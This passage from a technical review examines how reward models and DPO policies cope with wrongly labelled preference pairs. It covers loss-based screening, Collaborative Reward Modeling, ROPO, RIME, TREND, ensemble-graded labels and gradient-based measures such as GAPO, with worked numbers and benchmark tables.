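|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, correct label | 2, 3 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 100% |
| Spider, flipped and still contradicted | −2, −1.5 | 1.91 | 0.21 | 0% |
| Spider, flipped and then memorised | −2, 1 | 1.22 | 0.91 | 50% |
| Boiled egg, near-equal responses | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 100% |
| Median function, learned late | −1, 2 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 50% |

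Two pairs fit Zhang and colleagues' description of the ambiguous group, with high fluctuation and an accuracy of 50 per cent. One has a wrong label that the model memorised, and the other has a correct label that it learned late. The boiled-egg pair, which really is ambiguous, has the steadiest loss. It would join the high-fluctuation group only if the model memorised its label between the two readings. That may well happen to many close pairs, since the model can learn little else from them, but a memorised flipped label produces the same loss pattern.

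### What each half taught a policy

Zhang and colleagues trained a new reward model on each half and another on the full dataset. They then used each reward model to train a policy by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged the policies' responses to 300 randomly selected test prompts, reading the responses in shuffled order to cancel any bias toward the first one. The paper usually compares the policies' responses with "SFT targets", which probably means responses from the model after supervised fine-tuning but before any preference training.

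The policy from the low-loss half did better than the policy from the full dataset, although its reward model learned from only half as many pairs. The policy from the high-fluctuation half was clearly the worst on the helpfulness prompts, where it lost 47.4 per cent of its comparisons. On the harmlessness prompts it mostly tied, and it lost slightly less often than the policy from the full dataset.

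For scale, the main comparison in the 2025 version includes a policy whose reward model trained in the ordinary way on all of HH-RLHF:

| Test prompts | Win | Tie | Lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Harmless | 40% | 39% | 21% |

With 300 prompts, chance can shift a loss rate near one half by about six percentage points in either direction. The poor result on helpfulness still holds, but the slight advantage on harmlessness could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues write that both non-robust and ambiguous preferences "severely impair" the reward model, but the harmlessness result for the high-fluctuation half doesn't support this.

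The ties on harmlessness may arise because a reward model that has learned nothing useful gives the policy no consistent direction, while the training objective penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. Such a policy would change little and mostly tie with the model it started from. By the same reasoning, losing nearly half the comparisons on helpfulness requires a reward model that tends to score worse responses higher.

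Wrong labels in that half could explain this result, but so could the way the researchers selected the pairs. In a thousand pairs of equally good responses that differ only in length, with labels assigned by coin toss, the shorter answer would win about five hundred times. A reward model that favours longer answers would have a higher loss on those five hundred pairs. A new reward model trained only on them would learn a strong preference for shorter answers, because the shorter answer wins in every pair, even though the labels are individually no worse than those in the other half.

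Hard pairs are open to the same effect. If the model is biased towards tidy code, its high-loss pairs will include many where the untidy function is the one that works. Those labels are correct, but a model trained only on them might learn a bias towards untidy code. A group of pairs can therefore be harmful alone and still be useful when mixed with the rest. The better test is to remove the group and train on what remains. Comparing training on the low-loss half with training on the full dataset does this, and it gives the strongest result in the analysis, which is that the high-loss half as a whole did more harm than good.

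Even that comparison lacks a control, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a reward model on a random half of the pairs. So they can't separate the effect of choosing low-loss pairs from the effect of training on fewer pairs for fewer steps. The control matters even more for the two bad halves, since having less data may explain part of why they do worse than the full set.

Swayamdipta and colleagues did include such a control in their work on text classification, and the ranking came out the other way round. They trained separate models on different thirds of WinoGrande, the dataset of pronoun puzzles, and tested them on held-out WinoGrande items and on a related test from another source:

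| Training data | WinoGrande | Related test |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Highest-confidence third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Lowest-confidence third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most variable third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

High confidence corresponds to low loss. The third that most resembles Zhang and colleagues' robust set did worse than a random third, and the third that most resembles their non-robust set did better. One likely reason is label quality. WinoGrande's labels were validated after collection, and Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest that this is why few of its examples are hard for models to learn. When most labels are right, a high loss mainly marks examples the model can still learn from. HH-RLHF has many more doubtful labels, so a high loss there more often marks a bad label. Even on WinoGrande, training failed when the researchers used less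 than the most variable quarter of the data, and recovered once they mixed in some easy examples.

### A check against fresh labels

Earlier work from the same university includes the missing comparison with outside labels, on the same dataset. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the data, and computed the mean and standard deviation of each pair's margin across the ten models. This method measures disagreement between runs instead of fluctuation over time, and it doesn't depend on how many epochs a run lasts.

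About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative mean margin, even though all ten models had trained on them. If the losses in Zhang and colleagues' analysis have a similar distribution, the model ranks roughly half of the pairs in their non-robust set the same way the annotator did.

Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4 to relabel validation pairs, which they sorted by mean margin and divided into groups of 500. GPT-4's label matched the original for 16.4 per cent of pairs in the group with the lowest margins, 54.4 per cent near a margin of zero, and 95.6 per cent in the group with the highest margins. A strongly negative margin therefore points to labels that another judge would reverse. However, GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases, such as favouring longer answers, which could explain part of the agreement. The group with the lowest margins is also only about 6 per cent of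 the validation set, if that set was the dataset's 8,550 test pairs.

They also split the training data into ten equal parts by mean margin and trained a reward model on each, so the amount of data was constant, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' comparison with the full dataset. The models trained on the two lowest-margin parts did worse than guessing on the validation set. The next two parts gave about 50 per cent accuracy, and the other six clearly helped. Selection can push accuracy below 50 per cent even when labels are random, as in the example of long and short answers, but together with GPT-4's verdicts, the low accuracy suggests that many of the lowest-margin labels are wrong. On these figures, discarding the lowest-margin half of the data is too much, because it removes a tenth that helped as well as the harmful fifth and the uninformative fifth.

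The ten models disagreed most on the pairs with the highest and lowest mean margins. When Wang and colleagues sorted the data into twenty groups by mean margin, the standard deviation of the margin was stable in the middle groups, where the models scored the two responses similarly, and rose towards both ends. For their printed examples, the last column below approximates the spread of the loss by multiplying the spread of the margin by the pair's weight.

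| Prompt | Mean margin | Spread of margin | Weight | Spread of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Setting up a running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| A singer's home address | 9.16 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The two responses in the running pair are close. One asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of programme they are looking for. The pair's margin barely changes between models. In the pair about the singer, the chosen response refuses to give the address and the rejected one supplies it. This pair's margin varies the most between models, but its loss barely changes because the loss is almost zero at any large positive margin. The loss varies by far the most for the pair that all the models rank opposite to its label.

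The three examples fit the algebra, though they involve disagreement between runs rather than movement between epochs, and they are too few to show how the whole dataset behaves. A fluctuating loss is more likely to indicate a pair that the model contradicts or has only recently learned than two equally good responses. This is also consistent with how harmful the high-fluctuation half was on helpfulness, which would be odd if that half had contained mainly close pairs with uninformative labels.

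### The claim about gradients

In the main text of the 2025 version, Zhang and colleagues list mean loss, accuracy and loss fluctuation as their metrics. The 2026 revision, including its appendices, reports the same three. It doesn't report the length or direction of any individual pair's gradient, or how much that gradient changes from one epoch to the next. The phrase "irregular gradient updates" therefore describes an inference from the loss.

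The inference is partly right, because a pair's loss determines its weight in the gradient. For the memorised flip in the table of five pairs, the weight falls from 0.88 to 0.27 as the margin goes from −2 to 1. But the weight of the median-function pair, which is learned late, would swing too, and neither swing shows whether the pair's gradient points in a different direction from the others'.

To show that noisy pairs have irregular gradients in any further sense, a researcher would have to record each pair's gradient at several checkpoints and compare it with the average gradient of the other pairs. Doing this for all three billion parameters is expensive, but a partial version is cheap. The reward model computes its score by applying a final linear layer to an internal representation $h$ of the prompt and response, so the pair's gradient with respect to that layer's weights is

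$$-\sigma(-m)\,(h_c - h_r)$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the representations of the chosen and rejected responses. The model already computes both when it scores the pair. With these vectors, Zhang and colleagues could have checked whether high-loss pairs point against the rest of the data, at least in the last layer.

The claim that noisy preferences have high losses has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues call pairs noisy because their losses are high, which can't show that wrongly labelled pairs have high losses. Showing that requires pairs whose labels are known to be wrong. The revision has these only in a separate test that deliberately flipped some labels, where 78 per cent of the pairs with the highest loss under an ordinary reward model were flipped. The two-model filter the paper then proposes also selects pairs by their loss, so it doesn't depend on the claim about gradients.

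## Can a model screen its own training data by loss?

Training on the low-loss half of HH-RLHF gave a better policy than training on all of it, so a developer might let the reward model drop high-loss pairs while it trains. Zhang and colleagues warn that letting a model select its own training data in this way leads to confirmation bias. The model learned what a good response looks like from the same labels it is screening, so it keeps the pairs that agree with its errors, and training on them again reinforces those errors.

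### How screening strengthens an error

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs of equally good responses, and annotators chose the longer response in 600 of them. A reward model that can tell these responses apart only by length will learn to give the longer one a 60 per cent chance of being preferred. Its loss is then 0.51 on the 600 pairs where the longer response won and 0.92 on the other 400. If the developer drops the 30 per cent of pairs with the highest loss, all 300 come from those 400. The longer response now wins 600 of the remaining 700 pairs, and further training raises the model's estimate to 86 per cent. Filtering has amplified the annotators' slight bias towards longer responses, even though the discarded labels were no worse than the ones kept.

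Memorisation can start the same loop with individual pairs. If a model has memorised a fifth of the flipped pairs, those pairs have a low loss, pass the filter and are trained on again. A second model can help if each model selects the other's training data. If each has memorised an independent random fifth of the flips, the selected data still includes a fifth of the flips, but the model receiving it has memorised only a fifth of those, or 4 per cent of all flips. The exchange doesn't make the selection cleaner at first, but it makes each model less likely to keep training on flips it has already memorised.

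In the length example the exchange changes nothing. Both models learn the annotators' habit from the same pairs, so both drop the same 300.

### Two models that screen for each other

Zhang and colleagues' method, Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), extends the exchange used in co-teaching. It trains two reward models as follows:

1. At the start of each epoch, one of the models scores every pair, and the program sorts the dataset from the largest margin to the smallest.
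2. Both models compute their loss on every pair in the next batch.
3. Each model picks a fixed share of the batch, the pairs on which its own loss is lowest.
4. Each model takes a training step on the pairs that the other one picked.

The models drop 20 per cent of each batch when none or 20 per cent of the labels have been deliberately flipped, and 30 per cent when 40 per cent have been flipped. After training, the developer keeps whichever model does better on held-out pairs. For real data with an unknown noise rate, Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the rate by having experts or a stronger AI model relabel a random 5 per cent of the data, or about 8,000 pairs in HH-RLHF. The same procedure can train two DPO policies, using the DPO margin instead of the reward margin.

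CRM uses only the current loss and keeps no record of a pair from one epoch to the next. None of its steps use loss fluctuation, although this was one of the measures in the three-group analysis that motivated the method.

The sorting is meant to keep the two models at a similar level. Zhang and colleagues argue that noisy labels influence language-model reward models from early in training, so two models that simply exchange the pairs they select could pass errors to each other. Starting each epoch with easy pairs should give both models a sound basis before they train on the doubtful ones.

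As printed, though, the algorithm's sorting makes its filtering less effective. A batch cut from a sorted list contains pairs with nearly equal margins. The filter discards 30 per cent of each batch, even near the top of the list, where almost every label may be right, and keeps 70 per cent even near the bottom, where most may be wrong. If both models ranked the pairs identically and didn't change during the epoch, the selected data would contain almost the same proportion of flips as the full dataset. The filter can still lower that proportion because the models differ and keep learning. A typical run also has only two epochs, and the order in the first is probably close to random because the models haven't yet learned to score responses.

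### What each part contributes

Zhang and colleagues used variants of the method to train models on HH-RLHF and tested them on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs that a model ranks correctly.

| Method | No planted flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| One model screening itself | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
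| Sorting without filtering | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
| Exchange without sorting | 75.06 | 74.11 | 72.25 |
| Full CRM | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |

Self-screening did worst among the variants, as you'd expect from confirmation bias, but it still beat the standard model. The paper doesn't say whether the self-screening model also sorted its data, though exchange beats it either way. If the model did sort, screening lowered its score, because sorting alone scored 71.50 with 40 per cent flips. Otherwise, screening by itself added about three points to the standard model's score.

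Sorting alone, without removing any pairs, accounts for about seven of the ten points that CRM gains when 40 per cent of the pairs are flipped. One possible reason is that developers often reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, so the most doubtful pairs, which come last in the sorted order, would get the smallest updates.

The gain also doesn't grow with the number of flips. CRM leads the standard model by 11.1 points without planted flips and by 9.9 points with 40 per cent of labels flipped. Zhang and colleagues attribute gains on the original datasets to errors already in them. But the standard model lost only two points on RewardBench when 40 per cent of its labels were flipped, so the benchmark is a poor measure of the damage flips cause. On HH-RLHF's own test pairs, the standard model's accuracy fell from 68.05 to 59.99 per cent and CRM's fell from 72.39 to 61.12 per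 cent, leaving CRM about one point ahead at the highest noise level.

The share of pairs to drop matters a great deal when many labels are wrong:

| Share of each batch dropped | No planted flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.22 | 77.08 | 69.76 |
| 20% | 77.63 | 76.19 | 73.61 |
| 30% | 75.33 | 77.17 | 74.36 |
| 40% | 76.09 | 71.52 | 69.79 |

With 40 per cent flips, dropping 40 per cent of each batch scored lower than sorting without a filter. So although relabelling a sample would estimate the noise rate, that rate isn't a safe guide to how much to drop. Scores in the first column vary by one or two points without a pattern, which suggests that differences of this size may be due to chance. The two points that sorting adds to exchange could also be due to chance, although they appear at all three noise levels.

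Two collaborating three-billion-parameter models, built on the open model Qwen, used 2.6 times the computation, twice the memory and 2.2 times the training time of a single one. The computation figure follows from the rule of thumb that a backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. Each model scores the whole batch and then trains on 80 per cent of it, so the two together use 2.27 times the computation of ordinary training. The scoring pass before each epoch adds another 0.33.

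The Qwen pair scored 77.22 on RewardBench, while a single seven-billion-parameter model scored 72.96 and needed 2.33 times the computation of the small model. With Llama models, averaging the scores of two independently trained reward models gave only 68.79, so having two models isn't enough by itself. The partner's quality seems to matter too. Two seven-billion-parameter Qwen models reached 86.17 together, but pairing one of them with a three-billion-parameter Llama gave 81.98.

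### Where the benchmark gains come from

RewardBench has four categories. Chat Hard contains pairs designed to be easy to misjudge, and Safety includes requests that a model should refuse.

| Training data | Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 40% flips | Standard | 81.43 | 44.08 | 71.19 | 72.49 | 64.42 |
| HH-RLHF, 40% flips | CRM | 85.20 | 34.92 | 68.87 | 86.15 | 74.36 |
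| UltraFeedback, no planted flips | Standard | 94.69 | 48.46 | 68.71 | 74.73 | 71.76 |
| UltraFeedback, no planted flips | CRM | 94.41 | 52.41 | 56.29 | 84.30 | 74.61 |

When 40 per cent of the HH-RLHF labels are flipped, the improvement comes mainly from Reasoning. Chat Hard falls by nine points to 35 per cent, well below chance, and Safety falls by two. On UltraFeedback, Safety falls by twelve points even with no labels deliberately flipped. With 20 per cent flipped, the gap widens to 19 points (57.25 against 76.52 for the standard model).

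Small-loss selection could cause similar problems. If most pairs in a dataset reward the fuller answer, the few that reward a refusal will have a high loss, and the filter will tend to remove them. The same applies to pairs in which the more attractive response is wrong. Zhang and colleagues don't report what their filter removed, so this is a guess, but a developer who cares about refusals should check the discarded pairs before relying on the overall score.

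The standard model's overall score on HH-RLHF with 40 per cent of preferences flipped looks inconsistent with its category scores. Weights of 13 per cent for Chat, 16 for Chat Hard, 21 for Safety and 50 for Reasoning reproduce the model's overall score on UltraFeedback almost exactly, and all of CRM's overall scores to within about a point. On the flipped HH-RLHF data, the same weights give the standard model 68.8 instead of the reported 64.42, which would reduce CRM's lead from 9.9 points to 5.4. The ablation uses the same baseline score, so it may overstate how much each variant improves on ordinary training.

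The standard model's row for UltraFeedback at 40 per cent flips is also suspect. All five numbers match those for HH-RLHF without planted flips to the second decimal, so somebody probably copied the wrong row. This affects the paper's claim that CRM leads by 5.40 points on average at that noise level, because the average includes the repeated score.

Other tests suggest a real but smaller benefit. On two other sets of test pairs, RMB and RM-Bench, CRM led by between 1.3 and 4.0 points at 40 per cent flips. Its advantage did grow with noise when Zhang and colleagues applied it to DPO and compared the policies' answers to Arena-Hard's difficult prompts. Without planted flips, the CRM policy won 34 per cent of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 28 per cent. At 40 per cent flips, it won 51 per cent and lost 14 per cent.

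### A loss that gives up on contradicted pairs

Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to contradicted pairs, so the error in a wrong label goes straight into the gradient, as *PLC-DPO* (2026) also points out. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, reduce this weight and then filter by loss with a single model. Their loss adds a second term to the usual one:

$$\ell_{\text{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\Big[-\log\sigma(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\Big]$$

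The constant $\alpha$, set to 14 in the main experiments, controls the strength of the new term. That term never exceeds $\alpha$, however negative the margin becomes, so beyond some point a further contradiction adds little to it. Differentiating gives the pair's weight in the gradient:

$$w = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[1+\alpha\,\sigma(m)\big]$$

| Margin | Weight in DPO | Weight in ROPO |
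|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.27 |

Liang and colleagues say that their loss suppresses the gradients of samples with high uncertainty. But in the table, the pairs on which the policy is undecided get the largest weight, while pairs whose labels the policy firmly contradicts lose weight. The pairs that lose weight include flipped pairs, but also correctly labelled hard pairs such as the one with the median function.

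The two terms also train the model towards different probabilities. If 90 per cent of people prefer one response and 40 per cent of labels are flipped at random, a model trained with ordinary DPO ideally learns a probability of 58 per cent. A model trained on the new term alone would learn 100 per cent with or without the flips, even for a response that only 60 per cent of people prefer. Liang and colleagues keep some of the usual loss partly because it preserves more of the minority's view.

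Midway through training, the method drops the 20 per cent of pairs with the highest loss. This rule comes from minimising the weighted loss when each pair has a weight between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 80 per cent of the number of pairs. For a fixed model, the best weights are 1 for the low-loss pairs and 0 for the rest. Alternating between training and reweighting never raises the weighted loss, so the process converges. However, this does not prevent confirmation bias. In the length example, dropping 300 pairs and retraining also lowers the weighted loss, even as the model becomes more biased.

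For each dropped pair, the policy then generates several new responses to the same prompt. The program pairs them with the two original responses, always marks the original as better, and adds the new pair with the lowest loss. This keeps the prompt in the training data, but it again selects pairs whose labels match how the policy already ranks the responses.

Liang and colleagues report that the new loss makes the filter more accurate. On a dataset of Reddit post summaries, planted flips made up 60 per cent of the dropped pairs under ROPO and about 34 per cent under DPO. They don't give the overall share of flips alongside these figures. If 20 per cent of all pairs were flipped, DPO's loss would be a weak detector, and if 40 per cent were, it would be worse than random selection. Both terms of the new loss rise as the margin falls, so for any one model they rank the pairs in the same order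 as the ordinary loss. Any improvement must therefore come from how the model trains.

In their own tests ROPO held up well. On the Reddit summaries, a DPO policy built on the open model Mistral-7B beat the reference summaries 63.0 per cent of the time without planted flips and 49.6 per cent with 40 per cent flips. ROPO's win rate went only from 79.0 to 75.8. An experiment on UltraFeedback with 40 per cent flips separates the parts:

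| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 82.67% |
| New loss | 86.34% |
| New loss and filtering | 88.07% |
| New loss, filtering and replacement pairs | 87.70% |

Here the new loss improved the result about twice as much as filtering did, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part. The replacement pairs slightly lowered the result.

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result when they used ROPO to train reward models. On HH-RLHF with 20 per cent of labels flipped, the ROPO model scored 72.89 on RewardBench, well above the standard model. With 40 per cent flipped, it fell to 51.27, barely better than guessing and far below the standard model's 64.42. But on UltraFeedback with 40 per cent flipped, ROPO had the highest accuracy of the five methods on that dataset's test pairs, at 65.25 per cent.

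Errors already present in HH-RLHF may explain the collapse. If a quarter of its labels are wrong, reversing 40 per cent at random leaves 45 per cent wrong. With so small a majority of correct labels, a model can easily learn the wrong ranking at first, and a loss that gives less weight to pairs that contradict the model does little to correct it. The implementation may also contribute, since Zhang and colleagues list only ROPO's loss among the objectives they compare and may have left out its filtering.

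### Thresholds and exchanges in robot learning

Robot learning allows cleaner tests of whether a model can screen its own training data. Annotators compare two short clips of a robot's movements. In simulation, a known reward function can supply the correct labels, so researchers can flip some and know which ones are wrong. But new clips keep arriving as the robot's behaviour changes, and even correct labels can have a high loss because the reward model hasn't seen similar clips.

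Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, replace the fixed share with a threshold. They measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the label and the model's prediction, which for an either/or label is the same as the per-pair loss. Suppose every correctly labelled pair has a loss of at most $\rho$. The model then gives the right ranking a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so a flipped label gets at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, and its loss is at least

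$$-\log(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\log\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If no correct pair has a loss above 0.3, for example, every flipped pair has a loss of at least 1.35. The bound separates the two groups only while $\rho$ is below 0.69. If one correct pair has a loss of 1, a flipped pair may have a loss as low as 0.46, and the groups can overlap. Cheng and colleagues estimate $\rho$ from the pairs that passed the filter at the last update, so the threshold depends on the filter's earlier results.

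To avoid rejecting unfamiliar clips, the method raises the threshold by a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses. The multiple shrinks from 3 to 1 during training. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold in the example would start at 2.85 and end at 1.85. The method therefore keeps more pairs when the losses are widely spread. If a pair's loss exceeds a separate limit of 6.9, which means the model gives the label a probability below one in a thousand, the method reverses the label instead of dropping the pair.

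They also give the reward model a warm start. Before it sees any preference labels, it learns to predict how unusual each of the robot's states is compared with those already visited. This says little about the task, but no wrong label has influenced it. The table shows the effect with 30 per cent flips:

| Method | Walking, score | Pressing a button, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 431 | 22% |
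| Warm start only | 483 | 26% |
| Thresholds only | 457 | 65% |
| Both | 741 | 80% |

In the walking task, the thresholds barely helped without the warm start. Cheng and colleagues explain that the filter has too few labels at first to identify the wrong ones. The thresholds worked without the warm start in the button task, which used twenty times as many labels. Results varied widely across the five runs of each experiment, with standard deviations of 139 to 190 points for walking.

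They also tested the method on human labelling mistakes. Five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a simulated robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts. The robot learned to do several backflips in a row from 100 of these labels, and the method clearly outperformed training without a filter.

*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) uses three models that select training pairs for one another. The first model chooses low-loss pairs for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first. Each keeps 60 per cent of a batch. The models start from different random weights and train on the data in different orders, so that they make different mistakes. CRM's two models, by contrast, work through the same sorted list.

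On a simulated hammering task with 40 per cent of labels flipped, a model that trained on its own low-loss pairs did better than one trained without a filter, but worse than models trained with the three-way exchange. The exchange raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60 to about 80 per cent. Out of every 100 pairs, it would therefore keep about 48 correct and 12 flipped pairs, and discard about 12 correct and 28 flipped ones.

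Clean information from outside the labels helped at least as much. On the button task with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, training without a filter failed completely. The exchange raised the success rate to about 40 per cent. A single expert demonstration was not enough by itself, but adding it to the exchange raised the success rate to about 90 per cent.

Huang and colleagues also used labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash, an AI model that compared images of the robot's movements. On a drawer-opening task, 36.4 per cent of its labels were wrong, but the full method still succeeded about 90 per cent of the time. On two other tasks, up to half the labels were wrong and the method performed poorly. When wrong labels are as common as right ones, models have no correct majority to learn from, even if they exchange picks.

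### Grading pairs with an ensemble

An ensemble of reward models can also judge the pairs before the final model starts training. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, treat the average margin $\hat\mu$ of their ten reward models as a measure of how strongly people prefer the chosen response. They turn it into a graded label $q = \sigma(\hat\mu)$ and train a new model with the loss

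$$-q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest when $m = \hat\mu$. For the pair about studying for a test, whose average margin was −5.86, $q$ is 0.003, so training almost completely reverses the label. For the pair about running, $q$ is one half, and training pushes the two scores together. The original label affects the new model only through the ten earlier models, so the new model learns to reproduce their average margin. Averaging removes the mistakes that depend on the order of the training data, but an error that all ten learned from the annotators remains.

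On HH-RLHF, the accuracy of an ordinary reward model peaked at about 4,500 steps and then fell, while the model trained with graded labels stayed steady. The ordinary model's peak was higher than the other model's accuracy when Wang and colleagues tested against the original labels, but not when they used GPT-4's labels. They conclude that the higher peak came from fitting the annotators' errors.

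GPT-4 Turbo then compared the resulting policies on 100 prompts of each kind. The policy from the graded labels beat the one from ordinary training on harmlessness, with 69 wins and 7 losses. On helpfulness it won 24 and lost 16, a difference that could easily be chance. This method needs ten extra reward models, while CRM needs one.

Pan and colleagues look for a steadier standard in the text of the responses. Their method, SelectiveRM, compares each recorded score with the model's predictions for responses of similar meaning, and leaves out the share of the data that matches worst. It measures similarity with fixed numerical representations of the text, which don't change as the reward model picks up errors. In tests with planted flips, they compared its mean squared error with that of ordinary training and of co-teaching:

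| Dataset | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.057 |

Most of the improvement came from leaving out bad matches. Without the similarity measure, the error on PKU-SafeRLHF rose only from 0.057 to 0.062. The test was also easier for every method because each used representations from an existing reward model and trained only a small network on top of them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when wrong labels follow a systematic pattern, since such labels look consistent with one another. Annotators' preference for longer answers would be such a pattern.

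A validation set can provide the outside standard instead. *DORM*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, first weights each pair by the model's uncertainty and by how far predictions disagree, then adjusts the weights to improve performance on validation data. The validation set is an independent check only if its labels are better than the training labels. If the same annotators labelled both sets, weights that raise the validation score may preserve the annotators' shared labelling habits.

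## What do gradients reveal that the loss does not?

Screening by loss misses errors that many labels share, such as those caused by annotators' habit of choosing the longer response. A pair's loss is a single number, while its gradient has one number for every adjustable parameter, so the gradient might contain information that the loss lacks. The pair's gradient is the gradient of the margin, $\nabla_\theta m$, scaled by a weight that the loss already determines. Any additional information must therefore come from $\nabla_\theta m$, which describes how the margin would respond to a small change in the model.

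### Size, variation and agreement

The size of a margin's gradient is its length, $\|\nabla_\theta m\|$. When it is large, a small change to the model can move the margin a long way. Variation is how much the gradient's length or direction changes from one checkpoint to the next. Agreement is the cosine of the angle between the pair's gradient and a reference direction $d$, such as the average gradient of other pairs' margins:

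$$a = \frac{\langle \nabla_\theta m,\, d\rangle}{\|\nabla_\theta m\|\,\|d\|}$$

It is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they are opposed.

Reversing a label turns $\nabla_\theta m$ into $-\nabla_\theta m$. This changes the sign of the agreement but leaves the length and the amount of variation the same, so for a given model, only agreement depends on which response the annotator chose. Length and variation can still be related to errors, for instance if annotators make more mistakes on pairs to which the model is sensitive, or if training on a wrong label changes how the model handles that pair.

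How well a pair's gradient agrees with those of the other training pairs gives much of the same information as the pair's loss. A training step on other pairs changes this pair's margin by roughly the step size times the inner product of its gradient with theirs. In DPO every margin starts at 0, so a pair's margin later in training is roughly the running total of its agreement with everything the policy has trained on, including itself. A pair that keeps conflicting with the others ends up with a negative margin and a high loss. Agreement with pairs from outside the training set isn't linked to the loss in this way, so it is more likely to add new information.

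### What the measurements cost

Ordinary training computes one average gradient for a whole batch, not one for each pair. Measuring the size of each pair's gradient takes a separate backward pass, although the program can discard the gradient once it has recorded the size. Comparing directions is harder because the program has to store the gradients. For a model with eight billion parameters, one gradient at four bytes per number takes 32 gigabytes.

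| Measurement | Extra computation | Storage per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One backward pass per pair | One number |
| Variation in size | The same at every checkpoint | One number per checkpoint |
| Variation in direction | The same at every checkpoint | One gradient per checkpoint |
| Agreement with a fixed direction | One gradient for the direction, then two forward passes per pair | One number |

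Two shortcuts make it practical to compare gradient directions across a large dataset. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) first trained only a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA), which cut each gradient to 42 million numbers, or 160 megabytes. The gradients for 100,000 pairs would still take up 15.6 terabytes. They then shuffled the numbers in each gradient, gave each number a random sign and added them up in 65,536 groups, which nearly preserves the inner products between gradients. The compressed gradients of all 100,000 pairs fit into 24.4 gigabytes. Computing them took 11.1 hours, and comparing them took 92 seconds.

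The other shortcut avoids individual gradients altogether. To find how a pair's loss $\ell_i$ changes along a direction $d$, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, shift the model slightly forwards and backwards along $d$ and compute the loss each time:

$$\langle d, \nabla_\theta \ell_i\rangle \approx \frac{\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon d)-\ell_i(\theta-\epsilon d)}{2\epsilon}$$

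Without such shortcuts, computing time grows quickly. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), comparing 5,000 training pairs with 3,000 validation pairs took about ten hours on one H100 processor for a model with only one billion parameters. Scores that needed only forward passes took five minutes.

### A small step that tests every pair

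Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO) builds a gradient-based test into training. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, start from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. Its margin $M$ is the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. For each batch, GAPO does the following:

1. It computes every pair's margin and the gradient of the batch's average margin.
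2. It moves the policy a distance $\rho = 0.05$ in the opposite direction. For a step this small, no other direction lowers the average margin faster.
3. It computes every margin again with the shifted policy, which the paper calls the anchor. The amount by which pair $i$'s margin falls is its Anchor Gap, $\Gamma_i$.
4. It moves the policy back and takes a normal training step, in which each pair's gradient has the weight $\beta\,\sigma(\gamma-\beta\,\Gamma_i)$.

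The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how quickly the weight drops as the gap grows. GAPO never discards a pair or reverses a label. For a small step, the gap splits into three quantities:

$$\Gamma_i \approx \rho\,\|\nabla_\theta M_i\|\,\alpha_i - \frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\kappa_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the agreement between the pair's gradient and the batch's average gradient, and $\kappa_i$ is the curvature of the pair's margin along the step. When the margin is falling, positive curvature flattens the slope as the policy moves, so the margin falls less than a linear estimate from its gradient.

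Suppose a model has two adjustable parameters, and a batch contains four pairs with margin gradients (8, 6), (24, −7), (0, 7) and (−8, −6). The average is (6, 0), so the test step lowers the first parameter by 0.05. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the results are as follows, with each weight given as a fraction of the maximum, $\beta$:

| Pair | Size | Alignment | Curvature | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
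| Spider, correct label | 10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
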